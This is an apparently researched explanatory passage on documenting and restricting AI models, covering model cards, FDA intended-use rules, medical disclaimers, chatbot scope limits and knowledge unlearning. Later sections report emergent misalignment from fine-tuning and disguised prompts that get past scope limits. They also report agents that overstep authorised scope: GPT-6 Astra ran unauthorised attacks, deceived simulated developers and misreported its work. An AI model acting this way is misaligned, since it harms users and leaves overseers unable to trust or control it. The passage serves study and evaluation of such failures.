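Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes per model writing cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while those of the comparison models did not change significantly. The other batch, which ran into the Thanksgiving holiday, showed no clear difference. The experiment did not measure whether people misused the models less. If better cards mainly attract more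 users, total expected harm falls only if each use becomes safer by enough to offset the increase in use.

Gaps in documentation are more serious for agents, because they act as well as answer. An agent uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as filling in forms on websites, with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It covered eight safety questions for each agent and found no information for 135 of the 240 answers. The developers of 25 agents published no results of internal safety tests. Only four agents had a system card, a longer document similar to a model card, that covered the agent itself as well as the model inside it. Nine agents had published scores on tests of ability.

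Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same in the index as one that never tests. A buyer cannot tell the two apart either. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules, and the customer has to decide which to use.

### Intended use in medical device law

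In the United States, a developer's statement of what its medical software is for can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. The legal definition of a medical device, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The FDA regulates devices before and after they go on sale. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software outside the definition does not have to meet the requirements for devices.

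If the pharmacy advertises its chatbot as a guide to opening hours, the chatbot is not a medical device, even if its language model could tell shingles from eczema. Advertising the same software as a way to identify rashes probably makes it a device, and the FDA can then ask for evidence that it recognises them.

A 2016 law also excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, such software must meet all four of the law's criteria. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that one criterion rules out software that analyses a medical image. The exclusion also does not cover software meant for patients or caregivers. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to it.

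Regulating by intended purpose works well for a conventional tool. A program that measures tumours on scans has few other uses, so a manufacturer who tests it on scans has tested most of what it will do. A general language model, however, can answer medical questions even if its developer does not offer it for medicine. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that such models come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them that way.

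Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, simulated a clinician consulting two popular language models, neither authorised as a medical device, in a range of scenarios. The models readily gave advice of the kind the FDA regulates. An earlier version, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reports that they did so despite instructions to comply with the FDA's guidance. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* adds that this happened most often in simulated emergencies, when a real clinician would have the least time to check the answer. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

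The earlier title described the models as non-compliant, whereas the published one calls them unregulated. "Unregulated" fits the law better, because the FDA's device requirements largely don't apply to a model that its developer neither intends nor markets for medicine. Declaring that a model is not for medical use therefore reduces the evidence its developer must supply, even though people may get just as much medical advice from it.

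Some critics want the FDA to look past such declarations. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that the agency should treat ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, as an unregulated medical device. They say its intended use already includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care.

### The FDA's position in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software for clinicians. The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Haynes Boone considers the overall framework unchanged.

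The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which composes text or images. No device on the market in September 2026 used it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review have received the agency's "breakthrough" designation. The designation helps a product through development and review but does not allow its sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

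In August, the FDA (2026) opened a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices for comment. The agency acknowledges that these devices are harder to confine to an intended use, because people can ask them anything, their answers vary, and a manufacturer may later change the model or its instructions (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Because nobody can test every question in advance, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and then show that it performs as intended under real or realistic clinical conditions (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

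The tests might also examine whether a device stays within its stated purpose, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. This would be a considerable change, because the stated purpose now mainly determines what evidence the FDA asks for. Under such a test, the manufacturer would have to show that the product stays within that purpose.

A more doubtful idea is to accept greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The statistical argument for this is that a device can pass every test conversation and still have rare failures. But monitoring misses any failure that nobody notices or reports.

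The discussion paper imposes no requirements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments, and the FDA intends to issue formal guidance eventually.

### Disclaimers in the answers themselves

The FDA also asks whether including a line such as "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients less directive. Few patients will open a model card, but a disclaimer inside an answer reaches them when they are deciding what to do.

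Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include medical disclaimers. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online and asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. On average, 26.3 per cent of answers from 2022 models had such a disclaimer, compared with 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

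The trend is less clear than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers. Still, these disclaimers had nearly disappeared by 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in about 2 per cent of answers.

The result for medical images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025, but also that Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9 per cent of mammograms, 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and 26 per cent of skin images. If the four models from 2025 count equally, the average for that year should be about 10 per cent.

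Reported disclaimer rates depend heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not state the model's own limits. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both disclaimers and referrals, and found at least one of them in 99 per cent of answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of answers to written questions but 28 per cent of answers about images.

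A referral such as "See a doctor today" is probably more useful to a patient than "I am an AI", because it tells her what to do and she already knows she is using an AI. Either sentence is most useful when it accompanies dangerous answers rather than harmless ones, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often to images showing serious disease. But GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health and in only 0.3 per cent of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can lead to poisoning. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional cases, found almost no relation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

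These figures describe what models write. Sharma and colleagues did not observe patients, so their results cannot show how many people would have acted differently if the disclaimers had stayed.

### A sepsis model that kept to its purpose and failed

A system can stay within its written limits and still do its job badly. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplied hospitals with a model for the narrow purpose of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early warning matters because prompt treatment saves lives.

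Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. None of the three studies had a significant risk of bias.

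Results also varied widely between studies, from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's own range), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for its three sites but misleading for a hospital elsewhere. A statement of purpose such as "predicts sepsis in hospital patients" leaves out the conditions on which the accuracy depends.

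Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas Epic trains the second on local data and uses a newer international definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the study also found that most alerts were false (a low positive predictive value) and that the model burdened staff with many alerts.

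A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 15 per cent of the other 950. Staff then receive about 183 alerts, of which 40, or 22 per cent, are correct. If they stop taking the alerts seriously, the model will help fewer patients than its accuracy suggests.

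### What disclosure can do by itself

Epic's published figures were valuable because outsiders could check them. Epic had said what the model was for and how well it worked, so researchers knew what to measure and could recognise a result of 0.65 as a failure. If Epic had promised only to "support clinical decisions", showing that the model fell short would have been much harder. A hospital that reads these studies can test the model on its own patients, change the alert threshold or stop using the model without waiting for a regulator.

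Disclosure also helps buyers choose. A hospital comparing two products can reject the one whose manufacturer has published no test results. This works best when the buyer has staff who understand the figures and when a better product exists. Buyers of AI agents often cannot make this comparison, because most developers publish no such results.

A written limit can also settle who is responsible. If a developer warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens and a company uses it on tweets anyway, the company will struggle to blame the developer for the errors. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. The prospect of paying compensation may make companies more careful, but that effect depends on enforcement by the courts. A disclaimer can also shift responsibility to the person least able to bear it. For example, when a model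 advises a patient on her medicines and adds that it is not a doctor, the disclaimer may protect the developer more than the patient.

Without enforcement, a written limit is most likely to reduce harm when it is specific and its reader has both the means and a reason to act on it. A developer can program a minimum length for texts, and a hospital can compare a stated accuracy with its own records. A general warning on a model card, or a declaration that a chatbot is not for medical use, is less likely to help. A patient who asks a chatbot whether two of her medicines are safe together has no records to check the answer against and probably cannot judge it herself.

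## Chatbots and agents instructed to keep to one task

A model card describes a model's limits to people. A business that builds a chatbot can also set limits by instructing the model which questions to answer and which to turn away. Many chatbots with a single job, such as booking appointments or explaining a bank's fees, run on general language models that could also write a poem or solve an equation.

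### How a general model gets a narrow job

The easiest method is a system prompt, text that the operator writes and the software places before every conversation. The pharmacy's instruction to keep to opening hours is an example. A system prompt adds to the text the model reads before answering, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The customer's message is also part of that text, so a cleverly worded message can override the operator's instruction.

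Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the parameters. The pharmacy could train the model on a few thousand questions paired with the answers it wants, including polite refusals of questions about drugs. But training a model to decline questions about sleeping pills can leave its information about what they do intact, and removing that information is harder.

The pharmacy could also leave the main model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that reads each question or draft answer and blocks those that look off-topic. A filter has to interpret language, so unusual wording can get past it, but software that controls which tools an agent may use doesn't have to interpret the conversation.

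Operators tolerate these leftover abilities because, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, narrow jobs need broad language skills. To answer a customer who types "u open bank hol monday??", a model must cope with her spelling and work out which Monday she means. A model that can do this has usually been trained on enough text to discuss her prescription as well.

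### Off-topic questions, plain and disguised

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a system prompt keeps a model to its job. It defines operational safety as a model's ability to refuse questions outside its assigned purpose while still helping with questions inside it. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments and one for a bank. Few businesses are likely to write more careful prompts than these. Each set out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist attempts to override the rules, and a standard refusal, with examples.

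GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked them. Questions that any checker judged off-topic were replaced until all three agreed on the whole set. The 3,351 off-topic questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects. The researchers left out subjects that depend on opinion, such as moral disputes.

They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model disguise the off-topic questions to suit each assistant. For instance, an algebra problem sent to the appointment scheduler might become a problem about patients in a waiting room. A second model compared the disguised questions with the originals and judged that 98.55 per cent kept the same request. They put more than 220,000 questions to each model they tested, including translations into Chinese and Hindi.

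The researchers combined the results into one score:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts. R is the average of two refusal rates, one for plain off-topic questions and one for disguised ones. A chatbot that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from six families. For each family, the table gives the English results for the larger model they chose and the score of a smaller one. The other eight models were all from the Qwen family.

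| Family (parameters of larger and smaller model, in billions) | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score | Smaller model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 and 8) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-3 (235 and 30) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-OSS (120 and 20) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 | 62.6 |
| Phi-4 (15 and 4) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 48.6 |
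| Gemma-3 (27 and 12) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3 (70 and 8) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |

On average, these twelve models refused 70 per cent of the plain off-topic questions and 26 per cent of the disguised ones. Mistral's larger model and Qwen's have almost the same combined score but fail in different ways. Mistral's turned away more than a quarter of legitimate questions, while Qwen's answered 71 per cent of the disguised ones. A shop might prefer Qwen's because it loses fewer customers. For a guarantee, the refusal rate for disguised questions matters most, since it is the closest measure of how well the limit would hold against someone trying to get around it.

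Larger Qwen models generally refused more of the disguised questions, but not consistently. The two smallest refused only 1 or 2 per cent, while the one with 8 billion parameters refused 46 per cent, well above the 235-billion model. Lei and colleagues also tested Qwen models that reason step by step before answering, and concluded that reasoning makes models more likely to rationalise accepting a disguised question. Their figures support this for only some models. With reasoning, the 32-billion model's refusal rate fell from 17 to 4 per cent, but the 30-billion model's rose from 24 to 93 per cent.

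One breach also made the next more likely. The researchers began a conversation with a human-resources assistant with a disguised question that a model had already answered, then asked further off-topic questions. In this role, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6 to 53 per cent after the breach, and its refusals of disguised ones fell from 69 to 3 per cent. A failure rate measured on separate questions therefore understates how often a persistent user can get off-topic answers in one long conversation.

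The best commercial models scored much higher, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 97.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97.1 and GPT-5 at 89.0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.2 per cent of the disguised questions. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.952^20) of getting through at least once. Lei and colleagues also got leading commercial models to answer a coding question that the models' prompts ruled out, by disguising the request further. They describe a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for operational safety.

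An off-topic answer, such as a bank's chatbot solving an algebra problem, is not necessarily harmful. Lei and colleagues reply that answering a forbidden question, even a harmless one, shows a loss of control and signals that other safeguards may fail too. This goes further than their evidence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making weapons, whatever the system prompt says, and that training could hold even if the scope limit fails. The argument is stronger for topics that general chatbots discuss freely. If a model will explain drug doses to anyone, the only barrier to its doing so in a chatbot meant to discuss opening hours is the instruction to keep to that topic.

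### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message makes a model follow the system prompt less closely, so they tried adding a line after the message. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. In the other, they asked it to rewrite the question in its simplest form before responding, which removes much of the disguise.

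The reminder to focus on the system prompt raised the score of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model from 54 to 95, and that of Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model from 65 to 92. With the reminder, the Llama model refused 85 per cent of the disguised questions, up from 4 per cent, and still accepted 98 per cent of the legitimate ones. Rewriting the question helped less, raising the Llama model's score to 77 and the Qwen model's to 83. GPT-5 gained about three points from either method.

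Both additions made Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model worse. With the reminder, it accepted only 37 per cent of in-scope questions, half as many as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 per cent of the disguised questions after the reminder, up from 37 per cent, but it also refused 43 per cent of in-scope questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 67 to 19 per cent. Even in the best case, Llama answered about one disguised question in seven. An operator would have to repeat the test for its own model and in every language its customers use.

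### Training a model to refuse

The low scores in OffTopicEval came from models that had not been trained for the particular job. Yunis and colleagues at IBM had already compared prompting with several kinds of training across three model families. These included fine-tuning on examples, preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing of requests it should not fulfil.

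"Reducing the Scope of Language Models" concludes that training can confine a model to a scope. Ordinary fine-tuning was the best method when the training examples of irrelevant questions were diverse. When they were less diverse, Circuit Breakers, a method that trains the model to disrupt its own internal representations of unwanted requests, did quite well. The models tested are old by now, but the dependence on diverse examples probably still matters, because a developer can collect most of the questions a pharmacy's chatbot should answer but only a small sample of the ones it shouldn't. A model trained to refuse questions about history, cookery and football may do well in a test on those subjects and still answer a question about tax.

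### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the rate of such answers was about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

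Control models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer-security class. So the context in which the model learned to give the code mattered, since neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code alone produced the change.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so a developer can't rule it out by choosing a small model. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of code, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers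 from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activations to correct it roughly halved that share, to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.

These rates depend on which questions researchers ask and how they grade the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several critiques of the measurements, including one that calls for a better way to evaluate the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers by looking at the model's internal activations before the narrow training. This suggests that the training builds on tendencies already present.

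Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that a model has learned from its training text how different kinds of people write, and examples of bad advice push it towards the persona of somebody careless or malicious. The survey reports that Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with such a persona and could use it to control the misalignment. *Re-emergent misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. The security-class control is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the same insecure code should have eroded that training just as much. *Knowingly Wrong* proposes that misalignment can result from training a model to give answers that contradict its own beliefs.

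Soligo and colleagues found that a single direction, a pattern of change in the activations, produced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding it to a normal model made up to half of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. Models trained on different narrow datasets developed nearly the same direction. The group later argued that training produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than one confined to medicine or finance. This explains why the effect spreads, but it is compatible with the persona account and doesn't settle what the direction represents.

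A pharmacy that trains its chatbot on correct opening hours has little reason to expect the training to cause misalignment. The risk would be greater if it used thousands of old staff replies, many of which gave bad advice about medicines. Mixing in good examples may not reliably fix the problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards can hide the misalignment from general tests but leave it in answers to prompts that resemble the original training. The pharmacy would therefore have to test the chatbot on questions about medicines as well as on general ones.

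### Agents that exceed their instructions

A chatbot that strays from its task produces text, but an agent can change files or contact other computers. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines harm that coding agents cause while doing ordinary work for well-meaning users. In one case, an agent broke an explicit constraint and modified a configuration file, and the system then failed to start.

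*SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in working software projects. On its measure of harmful outcomes, where lower is better, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 54.7 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 per cent and most open models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. The tests were designed to expose failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in everyday use. In 47.7 per cent of harmful runs the agent had misunderstood the task, and in 25.4 per cent it had followed instructions that somebody had planted in the material it was reading. An agent that misunderstands its task can break a scope limit without any sign that it is doing so.

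The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a more serious kind of overreach in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. It published the results in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a security test in a simulated environment. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test. It deceived simulated developers and tampered with code that other people would rely on, without being asked to do so. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5.

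AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. The result therefore measures the model's own tendency to leave its scope, not how often the released product would succeed. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. Finding no attacks is also weak evidence unless there were many runs. By the rule of three, 50 runs without an attack would still be consistent with a true rate of 6 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

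Unclear instructions do not fully explain the attacks. AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, but many businesses use agents so that nobody has to answer them.

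OpenAI drew a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, stating in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both findings can be true because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI simulated a large volume of its own coding work, while AISI used earlier incidents to find situations in which an agent might overstep. A model can behave better across thousands of routine tasks and still behave worse in the few situations where leaving its scope would help it most. AISI's test is more relevant to a claim about serious harm because it examined situations in which the agent was more likely to exceed its limits.

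OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of the results of its own tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

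The decision shows that a developer can test a scope limit before release and act on a bad result. But Jain did not give a numerical threshold, so customers can't tell what rate of overreach OpenAI would accept. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. Chatbot operators face a similar trade-off when a stricter prompt turns away legitimate customers. An agent's persistence makes it useful, but can also lead it to cross a boundary it should have treated as final.

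OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had cut off their internet access. Cutting off access is a capability restriction, so it doesn't depend on the model's willingness to stay in scope. The released model has no general restriction on internet access to protect its users, who often want it to work online.

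In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety summary, which states that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An operator who relies on the agent's report to learn whether it kept to its task may therefore miss a breach, and needs a separate record of what the agent did.

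## Models with hazardous knowledge removed

A pharmacy chatbot trained to discuss only opening hours may still contain information about sleeping pills. Some knowledge is so dangerous that developers would rather a model didn't have it, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A model that truly lacks this knowledge has a capability restriction, which a user can't get around by rewording the question.

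Developers can make a model ignorant of hazardous material in two ways. Data filtering removes the material from the training text, so the model never learns it. Unlearning adjusts a model that was trained on everything so that it forgets the material. Unlearning costs much less because it starts from a finished model. A developer who filters has to decide what counts as hazardous before an expensive training run, and has to repeat the run to correct a mistake.

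Both methods matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can delete its filters, retrain it and keep the copy for good.

### Making a trained model forget

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, an unlearning method that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. RMU trains the model further on two samples of text, one to forget and one to keep, until the first produces internal activations close to a random pattern while the second produces much the same activations as before. When a user asks about the forgotten subject, the later stages of the model receive little but noise, and the answer is usually wrong. Circuit Breakers, which Yunis and colleagues used to confine chatbots to a scope, work similarly.

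The WMDP benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers consider unlearning successful if a model's WMDP score falls towards the 25 per cent that guessing would give, while its score on general exam questions stays the same.

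A model can do fairly well on the biology part of such a test without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on that part. A model can also do badly on the test and still have the knowledge.

### Suppressed or absent

When an unlearned model gives a wrong answer, either the knowledge is missing or something prevents the model from using it. Further training can show which is true, though asking more questions may not.

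Suppose a developer makes a model forget the capitals of 100 countries. Testers retrain it on the correct capitals of 50 of them and then ask about the other 50, which can't be worked out from the first 50. If the model now answers correctly, the knowledge was in its parameters all along, and the retraining only restored access to it. A model that had never encountered those capitals would still be guessing. The testers should run the same experiment on such a model, because retraining can also raise scores by making a model better at the format of the test.

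*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, reports that leading methods often fail this kind of test and concludes that they tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which unlearning was not meaningfully more robust under attack than ordinary safety training.

Results from 2026 mostly agree with this. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material after modest retraining, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they no longer worked properly on anything. If a developer reported only resistance to retraining, these damaged models would look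 the safest.

Newer methods may do better. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mainly change the largest patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores. Its method targets smaller patterns and substantially reduced the recovery of WMDP knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports more resistance than older methods, though less than a model retrained without the material. *BLADE* (2026) introduces another method but acknowledges that retraining undermines it too. Each team tested its own method, and an outside attacker may restore the knowledge in a way the team did not try.

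### Never teaching the model

O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI wanted to know whether a model resists retraining better if it never learned the hazardous material. They used the biology covered by WMDP as a harmless stand-in and built a two-stage filter.

In the first stage, a program searches every training document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training text contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. A word search is fast, but it can't distinguish a paper on making a pathogen more infectious from a leaflet about flu vaccines. The second stage therefore sends the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates the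 probability that each document is hazardous, and the filter removes documents that score above a set threshold.

The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as many arithmetic operations as training the language model, so the computation required is not a good reason to skip filtering.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they filtered the main phase of training by word search alone, removing every flagged document. In the final phase, they removed all the documents flagged by the word search (9.4 per cent) for one version, and only those the classifier also rated hazardous (5 per cent) for the other. The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that filtering by word search alone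 discarded a lot of harmless science.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology when they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when shown the answers side by side, though still worse than the unfiltered model. For this second format, O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868. They found no apparent loss of ability outside biology, including in general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

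The unfiltered model was a weak baseline. To save money, the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the full biology test, which is not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. A more capable filtered model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

Retraining separated the two approaches much more clearly. Several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters, are usually enough to undo a safeguard added after training. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining throughout a test of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject. In another test, which used unrelated, harmless text, models protected by Circuit Breakers quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models showed no gain in hazardous knowledge. Because the text could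 not have taught the models this knowledge, the results are good evidence that Circuit Breakers had suppressed it and that the filtered models lacked it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the filtered training text. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and in many cases it raised the models' scores on that subject.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise information from a few documents to answer a technical question, whereas it can learn rudeness from text almost anywhere in its training data.

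### Hazardous text supplied by the user

A model that never learned a fact can still understand and use it if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well with the passages, though they had done badly without them.

This limit is serious because AI agents routinely search the web and read what they find. A filtered model connected to a search engine lacks only the information that the search engine can't supply. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may add little in such cases, since the user could have run the same search. That is true of a single fact on a public page, but it is less reassuring if the user has 50 technical papers and needs help understanding and combining them.

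Circuit Breakers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because they disrupt how the model processes a subject wherever the information comes from.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little hazardous knowledge | Little hazardous knowledge |
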